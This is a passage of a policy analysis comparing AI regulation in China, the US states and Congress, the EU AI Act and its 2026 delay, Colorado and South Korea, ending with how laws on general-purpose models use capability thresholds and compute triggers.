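|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Ranking, pricing and assigning work | Security assessment |
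| Deep synthesis | January 2023 | Generated and altered media | Registry, security assessment |
| Generative AI | August 2023 | Chatbots and generators open to the public | Registry, security assessment, deep synthesis labels |
| Labelling | September 2025 | Visible and hidden marks | Labelling duties from both 2023 rules |
| Ethics review (trial guideline) | April 2026 | Ethics committees inside companies | Registry filing |

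### One product under six rules

Suppose a Chinese company sells a companion app that talks in a cloned voice. Its algorithm counts as a generating algorithm under the 2022 provisions, so the company files it in the registry. The deep synthesis provisions require the company to get consent from the person whose voice it copied. The generative AI measures govern its training data, and the labelling measures require it to mark the audio.

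The 2025 draft would also limit emotional manipulation, protect minors and require the company to get separate consent from users before using their conversations. Under the 2026 guideline, the company also needs an internal ethics committee. A government-organised panel of experts may have to review the app too, because it can affect people's emotions.

The duties are mostly cumulative and don't contradict each other. The two consents come from different people and protect them against different things. The later rules refer back to the same registry, so the company doesn't need a new filing system each time. Carnegie predicted in 2023 that the registry could work like this. Complying still takes effort, which a large company can manage, but a small one has to find and read six documents before it knows what applies.

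Carnegie also noticed that many Chinese requirements are too vague for new technology to make obsolete. Nobody can say exactly what "positive energy" requires of a voice model, so the CAC can apply the phrase to one without an amendment. But companies then depend on what officials decide it means. Analysts also told Carnegie's researchers that China would use the rules to tighten its control of information. A democracy that wanted the registry would need to separate it from information control.

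Enforcement has become more active. The University of Turku reports that local regulators have acted against services that never filed, and that the CAC has extended its "clean cyberspace" campaigns to the misuse of AI. Regulators also rely on older law. In February 2026 the market regulator publicised five cases of unfair competition, including one against people who had built counterfeit websites for the AI company DeepSeek. Impersonating a business was already illegal, so that case needed no AI rule.

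### Whether China still plans a general AI law

The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. The 2025 plan replaced it with a looser promise to advance legislation on the healthy development of AI. China does not appear to have adopted a general AI law since, and the University of Turku describes its approach as "small steps and targeted cuts".

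China's amendment to its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, put AI into national law for the first time. The amendment promises state support for research and calls for ethical guidelines and stronger risk assessment. It has no equivalent of the EU's list of high-risk uses.

In 2023 Carnegie thought the separate rules might become building blocks for a comprehensive law, as earlier internet rules had for the 2016 Cybersecurity Law. That could still happen, but the registry and shared assessments already give the CAC much of what it would want from a general law, which may explain why nobody seems in a hurry to pass one.

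### Election deepfakes in four states

American states have no common regulator. The National Conference of State Legislatures, which tracks their bills, found that 38 states adopted or enacted about 100 AI measures in 2025, and that every state considered some. The total includes resolutions and study groups, so it overstates how much law a company has to follow. Subjects include sexual deepfakes, government use of AI, digital replicas of performers and safety duties for the largest developers.

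Election deepfakes, realistic fakes that show candidates saying or doing things they never did, are a good capability to compare across states. By 2025, more than half the states had a law about them, and four of those laws show how much the definitions vary.

| Law | Media covered | Period covered | Does a label make it legal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2019 | Video only | 30 days before an election | No |
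| Minnesota, 2023 | Video, images and sound | 90 days before an election, as first passed | No |
| California, 2024 | Images, video and sound | 120 days before, and sometimes 60 days after | Yes, for parody |
| New Hampshire, 2024 | Video, sound and other media | 90 days before an election | Yes |

The Texas law would not have covered the fake Biden call, because it applies only to video. Legislators wrote it in 2019 with face-swapping in mind. Minnesota's law would probably have applied, because its definition includes sound recordings. New Hampshire passed its law a few months after the calls, too late to use against Steve Kramer, whom a jury acquitted of charges under older statutes.

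Minnesota also limits its ban to fakes that depend substantially on technical means rather than on a person's skill at impersonation. The deepfake law therefore would not apply if a campaign hired a good mimic to record the same false message, even though voters would be just as misled. The distinction makes sense only if cloning adds harm by making fakes cheaper or more convincing, which the legislature assumed but didn't measure.

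### What the courts did

Christopher Kohls makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan. In July 2024 he posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement, using a clone of her voice. Governor Gavin Newsom said such videos should be illegal. He signed the California law in September, and Kohls sued the same day.

Federal judge John Mendez suspended most of the law within weeks and struck it down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. One problem was that the law required a parody to carry a disclosure as large as the biggest text on the screen, which would have filled the whole picture in Kohls's video. Mendez also thought a ban went further than necessary because opponents could answer a misleading video with speech of their own.

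A companion law required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes. Mendez struck that down too, but for conflicting with Section 230, the 1996 federal statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Section 230 thus already overrides some state capability rules.

Kohls also sued in Minnesota, with state legislator Mary Franson, but a federal judge refused to suspend the law in January 2025, and an appeals court agreed. Kohls labels his videos as parody, so the law did not clearly threaten him, and Franson had waited too long to ask for urgent relief. Neither court decided whether the law is constitutional. A California trial court's ruling does not bind judges elsewhere, so campaign lawyers have to treat the other states' laws as enforceable, though some may not survive a challenge.

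California had passed a narrower law in 2019 that covered the 60 days before an election and exempted satire. Five years later the legislature doubled the period and required parody to carry a label, and the state lost in court. Legislators do learn from earlier rules, but here they learned mainly that the first law hadn't covered enough, and only the court ruling taught them that a law can also cover too much.

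### The patchwork complaint

Supporters of a national standard call this a patchwork. The office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said in a press release that his bill would "prevent a patchwork of state regulations".

The burden depends on whether the rules conflict. If they differ only in degree, a company can follow the strictest one everywhere, for example by using the largest label any state requires. But New Hampshire allows a labelled parody that Minnesota could treat as a crime. Somebody who wants to post it nationally has to block viewers in Minnesota or not post it at all, in which case Minnesota's law also keeps it from viewers in New Hampshire.

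Companies have to review each state's law even when the laws are compatible. If a legal review costs an illustrative 5,000 dollars a state, covering 25 states costs 125,000 dollars. A large platform would barely notice, but a five-person company might decide not to offer the product. The complaint about separate state laws is therefore strongest for small firms, although large firms make it most loudly. It is weaker for capabilities like sexual deepfakes, where the states largely agree on what they want removed and a platform can remove it everywhere.

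### Federal attempts to override state laws

Republicans first tried a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, inside their 2025 budget bill. The Senate voted 99–1 to take it out.

President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The Justice Department set up the task force in January. In June, three months after the deadline, the Commerce Department had still not published its list of onerous laws, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), so it is unclear which states could lose the money.

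An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the White House needs Congress to override one. In its legislative framework of March 2026, the White House asked for a single set of national rules, though Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) notes that the framework did not change any company's obligations. Under the framework, states would keep their consumer protection powers but could not regulate how companies develop models or make developers liable when other people misuse those models.

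On 4 June Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The time limit was meant to force Congress to revisit the subject, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

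The draft would have left in place state laws on the deployment and use of AI, along with general laws on civil rights, privacy and child sexual abuse material. It would have turned three state laws on catastrophic risk, from California, New York and Illinois, into federal standards that state attorneys general could still enforce. It would have overridden two other California requirements, one that developers publish summaries of their training data and one that large AI companies watermark generated images, audio and video. A federal agency would have written voluntary standards for marking such content instead.

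The watermarking law is a capability rule, and it shows how hard it is to separate development from use. A developer builds the marking step, but the software adds a mark each time a customer makes a clip, after deployment. A consent check on a voice-cloning website would probably have been allowed under the draft, because it happens when a company offers the product. A duty to train an image model to refuse certain requests, one of the safeguards the EU suggests for intimate images, probably would not have been.

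Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that safety groups criticized the draft on the day it was released. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it turned the floor set by state laws into "a federal ceiling".

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill in July, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would stop states from placing new duties on developers in only three areas, which are transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, as they relate to catastrophic risk from the most powerful models. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would preserve state rules for deployers and users, laws protecting minors and laws that apply generally. The summary does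 not mention a three-year limit.

Supporters justify the bill by pointing to the patchwork of state AI rules, but this version would do almost nothing about the rules on specific capabilities. A campaign would still face different deepfake laws in Texas and Minnesota, and a voice-cloning company would still have to comply with Tennessee's ELVIS Act. The bill is a defensible place to start, since it would spare a handful of developers from writing separate safety reports for several states, and its sponsors may have decided that this was the most they could pass.

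The Senate has been working on its own AI bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that negotiators wanted to require developers of the most advanced models to guard against catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the bill would override state AI laws, though it is unclear how many because the negotiators had published no text. By the end of September the talks had stalled. Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee responsible, told Semafor that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

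| Proposal | State laws affected | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly; lawsuits and pressure through broadband money | In force |
| House discussion draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing models, for three years | Overtaken by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Not passed; sponsors rewriting the override |
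| Senate draft | AI laws, to an unpublished extent | No agreed bill |

Democrats won both chambers in November, and any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January lapses. On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which a state law would stand if it protected people more than the federal one did. That answers Carson's objection but largely abandons uniformity, since stricter state laws are what companies complain about. Somebody would also have to decide which law is stricter. For example, a state might require a confidential audit every six months, while the federal law requires a published audit every year. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate Democrats, wants mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and a joint committee on AI. Neither idea settles what happens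 to state laws.

### The states' reply

The states make two arguments, one about the limits of federal power and one about results. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that has consistently sided with the states, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. When the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July to declare that federal law implicitly overrides laws like Colorado's general AI act, EPIC replied that the agency also lacked that authority. This is EPIC's strongest argument, because a court would have to find that the state law conflicts with a law Congress passed, and Congress has not passed a general AI law.

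The California Attorney General (2025) told congressional leaders that the state is home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies despite its long record of regulating technology. The figure shows that regulation hasn't driven the industry away, but not that fifty different sets of state rules are harmless. Those companies were in California before most of its AI laws existed, and the firms that differing state rules would hurt most are too small to appear in a top 50.

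A better argument for the states is that they act when Congress doesn't. Texas had an election deepfake law in 2019, and Congress still hasn't passed one. States can also test ideas with limited harm if a law fails. When California's law turned out to be unconstitutional, New Hampshire's stayed in force.

The US states do not reuse parts of earlier rules as China does. China's registry and security assessment carried over from rule to rule because one agency was involved in nearly all of them. The states could get some of the same benefit without a common regulator or an act of Congress. The Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers appointed by the states, has drafted model statutes for over a century, and every state has adopted its commercial code in some form. It could draft a model definition of a deepfake that covers sound as well as video, with a single label size. Minnesota could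 then still ban deepfakes that New Hampshire only labels, but companies would know that both states meant the same thing by the term.

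## Running a general framework: the EU AI Act and its amendment

American states write their own deepfake laws, so a campaign has to deal with several definitions of a deepfake. The EU's AI Act gives 27 countries one set of definitions. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its heaviest duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

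### How the Act sorts a capability

The Act sorts AI systems into four categories, mainly by their use. Article 5 bans a short list of practices. High-risk systems are legal if their providers meet certain conditions, such as managing risks, using suitable training data, keeping records and letting people oversee the system. A third group, which includes chatbots and tools that make deepfakes, is mostly subject to disclosure rules. Almost no duties apply to the remaining systems, which probably include most AI software. General-purpose models have separate rules.

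A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an independent safety assessment under EU law, such as a lift, or because its provider intends it for a purpose listed in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

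Emotion recognition can fall into more than one category. The Act defines it as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their face or voice. Suppose a call centre buys software that detects anger in people's voices. Using it on the staff is illegal, because Article 5 bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Using it on the customers, even during the same call, is high-risk but legal, and the company must tell them. Software that looked for anger in the wording of customers' emails would fall outside the definition, because wording is not biometric data.

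Face recognition is spread across the categories in a similar way.

| Use | Category | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Call centre monitors its staff's voices for emotion | Banned, with medical and safety exceptions | Ban applies |
| Call centre monitors its customers' voices for emotion | High-risk, with a duty to tell them | Only the duty to tell them applies |
| Police match live street cameras against a list of wanted people | Banned, with narrow exceptions such as finding a kidnapped child | Ban applies |
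| Company collects photos indiscriminately from the web to build a face database | Banned | Ban applies |
| Police search recorded footage for a suspect's face | High-risk | High-risk duties do not apply yet |
| Phone checks its owner's face before unlocking | Minimal risk | No specific duties |

Sorting by use lets the EU restrict police cameras without restricting phones. It works less well for a capability such as voice cloning, whose main danger is the same almost everywhere. Voice cloning mostly falls under the duty to mark artificial audio, which criminals will ignore. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) suggests that systems intended for scams, such as ones that impersonate a family member, might also fall under the existing bans on manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities. But those bans require significant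 harm, and the Commission is waiting to see how national authorities interpret that, so it is unclear whether a grandfather's loss of 2,000 euros would qualify. Some respondents to a consultation suggested banning voice clones in consumer products, but the Commission did not think the case was strong enough.

### How the Act is meant to keep up

The Commission has to review the list of bans and the Annex III list every year, but it has different powers over each.

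Only Parliament and the Council can change the bans, and they must pass new legislation to do so. The Commission can propose a change, and has said it will consider doing so when a harmful practice undermines EU values or fundamental rights and other EU law does not fully address it. The Commission can change Annex III without new legislation through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for an extension. It can add only uses within the eight existing areas, and each new use must be at least as risky as those already listed.

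That limit matters for new capabilities such as chatbots that offer therapy. One government asked whether these should be high-risk. The European Commission replied that most don't fit any listed use unless they also recognise emotions, and that it would keep watching. Therapy chatbots don't clearly belong to any of the eight areas, so adding them to the list might take new legislation. The Commission has until August 2028 to report on whether the areas need changing.

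Standards and guidelines fill in the detail. The Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, for example, without saying how accurate a tool that ranks job applicants must be or how to test it. The EU leaves such questions to two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. A company that follows their published standards is legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. The European Commission also issues guidelines on what the Act means. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges that these are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

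| Updating tool | Who decides | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| List of bans | Parliament and Council | Two bans added in 2026 |
| Uses in Annex III | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | First review recommended no change |
| Areas in Annex III | Parliament and Council | Review due by August 2028 |
| Technical standards | CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request | One published by October 2026 |
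| Guidelines on what is high-risk | Commission | Draft in May 2026, after a February deadline |

The first yearly review was due in August 2025, according to *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The Commission finished it on 20 May 2026, nine months late. The only gap it found in the bans was AI that makes sexual images of children, or of other people without their consent. By then Parliament and the Council had each backed a ban on such images, so the review did not prompt the change. The review's evidence on incidents stopped at the end of May 2025, seven months before Grok users flooded X with fake nudes.

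Several respondents wanted a ban on using emotion recognition on migrants. In its review, the Commission declined for now because there was no evidence that the high-risk rules would fail to protect them. This reasoning is circular, since those rules had not started to apply and no such evidence could exist.

### Why the EU moved the dates

The duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to write the supporting standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service. The first standard, on how a provider should manage quality, appeared in October 2026, while the rest were still in development.

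National governments were also late in appointing the authorities that supervise most companies, and the Commission noted in its May review that this was still under way. The unofficial *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, from AI Law Wiki, counted only eight countries with a listed point of contact by March. The Commission published its draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk on 19 May, less than 11 weeks before the duties were due to start (Duball, in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*).

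The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, and Regulation 2026/1744 made it law. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

| Duties | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
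| Bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The regulation also narrowed what counts as high-risk. An AI feature in a regulated product is no longer a safety component if it only improves convenience, efficiency or performance, unless its failure would endanger people. Software that sends a lift to the busiest floor would probably be exempt, while software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger would not.

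Lawmakers also took AI in machinery out of most of the Act. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's separate law on machines, to apply by August 2028. For other products, it can lift particular duties where the product's safety law already protects people equally well. These changes make a general law somewhat more sector-specific. They are sensible, since a factory robot's maker already deals with machinery inspectors, but they mean that a company can no longer find all its AI duties in one place.

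### Repair or extra time

The case for the delay is that without it, a company selling software that ranks job applicants would have had to show that the software was accurate and fair enough, with no agreed test and, in some countries, no regulator to ask. Small companies would have struggled most, as they do with the patchwork of American state laws. Banks, which use AI to score loan applicants, welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

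Lawmakers also kept most of the substance. The Commission had wanted to drop the registration requirement for providers who decide for themselves that a system in a high-risk area poses no significant risk. Cooley reports that Parliament and the Council kept the requirement and only simplified the form. They added the two new bans as well. The website guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* therefore calls it misleading to say simply that the AI Act was delayed, and correctly notes that nothing already in force stopped applying. But one existing duty became weaker, as companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough and only have to take measures to support that understanding.

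Critics of the delay disagree about what the Act should require, but both sides imply that a later date won't fix the problem. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the Act asks too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". On this view, companies will face the same excessive demands in 2027. AlgorithmWatch objects that the bill postponed safeguards for the people these systems judge.

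The dates support that part of the criticism. The original plan gave companies about 15 months between the standards' deadline and the start of the Annex III duties. To have that long before 2 December 2027, they would have needed every standard by early September 2026, but the first came in October. If the rest arrive in June 2027, companies will have six months.

Lawmakers chose a fixed new date that applies whether or not the standards are ready. The Commission had proposed starting the duties six months after it confirmed that enough support was available, and by December 2027 at the latest. A fixed date is easier to plan for but could produce the same emergency again. If the standards are late, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" under Article 41, an option the University of Turku mentions. It would be prudent to start drafting them now.

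The least defensible part of the delay is its effect on systems already on sale. A high-risk system sold before the duties begin doesn't have to comply unless its design later changes significantly. The cut-off moved with the start date, so a hiring tool first sold in November 2027 can stay on the market indefinitely under this exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. Many AI products change often enough to lose the exemption, but the rule gives companies a reason to sell early and then avoid improving what they sold. Lawmakers could have given companies until December 2027 to comply while exempting only systems sold before August 2026.

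By the spring of 2026 a delay was the right choice, because enforcing duties when nobody could test compliance with them would have hurt careful companies most. But the EU had caused the emergency, and companies that had prepared for August 2026 gained nothing by doing so.

The standards process is slow, and critics have also called it opaque and open to capture by large technology companies, which can afford to send experts to the meetings, the University of Turku reports. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) addressed the complaint about opacity. These problems matter more for AI than they would for a standard on plugs, because a standard that sets an acceptable error rate for a hiring tool also determines how much unfairness the EU will tolerate.

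### Colorado and South Korea

Colorado passed the first broad state AI law in May 2024. Governor Jared Polis signed it but asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. The law covered AI that plays a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as those about jobs, loans, housing or health care. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and deployers had to assess each system's impact and tell people when it was in use.

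The duties were due to start in February 2026. Legislators could not agree on changes, so in August 2025 they postponed the start to 30 June 2026. In May 2026, before anyone had to comply with the act, they appear to have replaced it with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and focuses on telling people about automated decisions and letting them ask for a human review. If that timetable holds, Colorado's first duties will take effect more than two and a half years after its first general AI law.

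South Korea's framework act took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026. It combines support for the AI industry with duties for "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, hiring and lending. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with such a system or with generative AI, and must label AI-generated content. Unlike the EU's act, it has no list of banned practices. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly 20,000 dollars), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

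South Korea's law took effect on schedule partly because it required less. A company can add a notice to its website in an afternoon, but proving that a hiring tool treats applicants fairly takes data, testing and some agreement on what "fair" means. The EU and Colorado both postponed more demanding duties like this one. However, a notice does less for rejected applicants, who may learn that software was involved without learning whether it was wrong.

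### Coverage, burden and the missing evidence

The best evidence on the AI Act's coverage is the European Commission's own review of 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, taken from an OECD database. Almost half fell outside the Act or were covered well enough by other EU laws. Many of these concerned copyright, privacy or military AI. Another tenth involved products such as medical devices and self-driving cars. About 30%, or some 1,100, needed closer review because they might fall under the Act's bans or high-risk areas.

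So even a general framework leaves a lot to other laws. The review also found harms that seemed to fit the areas named in the Act but were not clearly covered by it. For example, deepfake campaigns against politicians belong to the area of justice and elections but don't clearly match any use listed there.

The database can't show how much the high-risk duties matter, because it relies mostly on news reports. A fake video of a president gets into the news, but usually not the case of an applicant whom software rejects unfairly, and who may never know that software was involved. The incidents also come from all over the world, so they don't measure harm in Europe.

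There is less evidence on cost. The University of Turku cites a projection that the Commission's wider package would save businesses up to 5 billion euros in administrative costs by 2029. That package also changes data-protection and cybersecurity rules, so the figure doesn't measure the cost of the AI Act. The law has not yet required any company to complete the high-risk process, so every estimate of its cost is a forecast.

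The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and the last high-risk duties will apply in August 2028, seven years later. The ban on intimate images was much quicker, partly because a suitable bill was already under way. It also needed no new standards before it could start, and it was added to a law that already provided for fines and regulators. A framework can therefore make a later capability rule faster to write even while its own main duties have yet to apply.

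Enforcement has barely started. Companies have had to obey the first bans since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them applied only from August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission was being criticised for enforcing the Act slowly and assigning few resources to the work. To prepare for 2027, the Commission is testing a form on which some users of high-risk systems, such as public bodies, will have to describe the effects on people's rights. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

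The EU should also measure discrimination in hiring software before the duties begin in December 2027. Researchers already test employers for discrimination by sending them matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name. They could run the same test now on companies that use hiring software, and repeat it after the duties begin. Because older systems are exempt, compliant and exempt tools will be on sale at the same time, which would allow a rough comparison. Without a baseline, nobody will be able to tell whether the duties made hiring fairer.

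## Dealing with capabilities that arrive inside a general-purpose model

Regulators writing a rule for voice cloning could once identify the companies that sold the technology. A leading model of late 2026 can translate a hospital discharge sheet, talk the patient through it, write the hospital's booking software and search that software for security flaws. A single update can change all four abilities at once.

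Rules on each use still apply, including the American rule requiring a qualified translator to check the sheet. Lawmakers still have to decide whether to regulate the model too, and how.

### How general-purpose models differ from task-specific systems

Wang and colleagues identify four differences that matter to regulators.

Software that ranks job applicants and software that scores borrowers both help somebody make a decision about a person. Both raise questions of fairness and explanation, so one set of duties can suit both. A general-purpose model can do this work, but it can also write children's stories, where the risk is unsuitable content, and fix code, where the risk is insecure software. These uses share little except technical properties of the model, such as the computing power used to train it, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to harm. Rules for the whole model therefore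 tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

General-purpose models make oversight harder because new uses are easy to create. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) examines this problem in British policing. Narrow tools took labelled data and specialist engineers to build, so police forces had few of them and auditors could keep up. With a general-purpose model, a new use requires only a prompt.

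A general-purpose model has no single task to test it on, so testers usually measure broad abilities such as reasoning, and those scores may be a poor guide to how well it does a particular job. Results also change with the prompt and any further training. Open-ended writing may have no agreed standard of correctness. For example, a summary of a witness statement can mislead by leaving something out even if every sentence in it is true.

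Relins and Birks want police to pause operational use until better evidence exists. Their objection applies more strongly to certifying a whole model than to testing one use. A hospital, for example, can still run a chatbot on 500 discharge sheets in Armenian and count the dangerous errors, as long as it repeats the test when the model changes.

General-purpose models raise legal concerns that hiring software did not, such as reproducing a novel, defaming a stranger or helping someone make a weapon. Each concern belongs to a field of law with its own experts. Wang and colleagues warn that a single framework could oversimplify these concerns and leave out the people who know most about them.

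The maker of a task-specific system usually knows what its customer will do with it. With a general-purpose model, one company may train the model, another adapt it, a third build it into a product and a fourth use it. Liability normally depends on what a company could foresee, so a telephone maker isn't normally liable for crimes planned by phone. Product law can separate a faulty part from the machine around it, but further training alters the model itself, so a court may struggle to tell whose change caused the harm. Wang and colleagues still don't excuse the model makers, because they are few and control the core technology.

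### Regulating the model maker, the application maker or both

Wang and colleagues generally advise regulating uses, which puts most duties on the companies that build and run applications. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) how this could make products less safe.

In their mathematical model, a model maker first decides how much safety to build in, and an application maker then adds more. The two share revenue that rises with the final level of safety. In the simplest version, each company's profit is

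share of revenue × final safety − (safety it added)²

A regulator can set a minimum for either company or both. The table applies their formulas to an equal split of revenue.

| Rule | Model maker adds | Application maker adds | Final safety | Model maker's profit | Application maker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Application must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
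| Model must reach 0.50, application 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Requiring the application maker to meet a minimum safety level of 0.40 lowers safety by a fifth, from the 0.50 that the companies would reach without the rule. The model maker knows that the application maker has to reach 0.40 by itself if necessary, so it stops spending on safety and keeps its half of the revenue. When strict rules bind both companies, safety doubles and both earn more, because each can invest knowing that the other must too.

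Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this simple version, some weak minimum on the application maker always lowers safety, however the two companies share the revenue. A minimum at or above the unregulated level can't have this effect. In a numerical example with three applications, regulating only the model maker raised safety slightly, and regulating both did better.

The result depends on customers paying more for safer products and on regulators catching every violation. Neither condition holds for a criminal's voice-cloning tool, and the theory still needs testing on real companies. The result is a good reason to avoid weak rules that bind only application makers, but it doesn't show that existing rules of this kind have backfired.

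American state laws on the most advanced models regulate the companies that develop those models rather than the companies that build on them. New York's law, for example, does not count companies that only build on other companies' models as "frontier developers", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The EU's AI Act places duties on both groups.

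### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards. It lets a regulator deal with one dangerous ability without treating the model's other abilities as dangerous.

The developer first describes a danger precisely enough to test, such as a model that can break into well-defended networks without human help. It then picks tests that stand in for that ability, sets a threshold score, and writes down what it must do if a model reaches that score, such as tightening security around the model, filtering users' requests or delaying release. The developer tests each new model before release and again after significant changes.

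The warning line has to sit well below the real danger, because models improve between tests and safeguards take time to build:

warning level = danger level − monthly gain × (months between tests + months to prepare safeguards) − gain from better tools

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it scores 80% on a hacking test. Scores rise by 5 points a month, tests run every three months, and safeguards take two months to prepare, so scores could rise 25 points before safeguards are ready. Better tools could add another 10 points, which puts the warning level at 45%. Even that may be too high, since changing the software around Astra raised its score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points.

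Astra is also an example of a threshold in use. In August 2026, OpenAI said that the model had reached a critical threshold for carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks autonomously. Fortune (2026) reports that the company paused some internal work until it had stronger security controls. It released Astra on 3 September. The threshold affected what OpenAI did, but the company had written it, run the tests and decided when the safeguards were good enough.

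### Thresholds in law

Under the AI Act, developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can also add a model to the group because of its capabilities (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*).

Developers can voluntarily use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with these duties. Its safety chapter covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. Developers that sign must define measurable risk tiers by what a model can do, and put them in a published or summarised framework. They must also name who inside the company oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks each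 risk, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). These roles matter because a risk tier has little effect if nobody has the authority to hold back a release.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027, according to KPMG. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reports that New York amended its law in March to match California's closely. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that defines capability thresholds.

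Neither state sets the thresholds itself. SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers to identify capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk", defined as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Using a cloned voice to rob one person falls far outside this definition.

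The definition contains a marginal-risk test, which excludes information that people could already get in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model", such as a textbook. The exclusion does not cover information available only from a rival developer's chatbot.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California's law does not. The requirement counters an incentive to be vague. Violating a published framework is illegal, so a company takes a bigger legal risk by promising something specific than by promising to act responsibly.

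| | EU code and AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Computing trigger | 10²⁵ operations, or designation | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | Depends on the type | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

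A company with a turnover of 20 billion euros risks a fine of up to 600 million euros in the EU. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes a cap of 1 million dollars in California, which is less than half an hour of that company's revenue.

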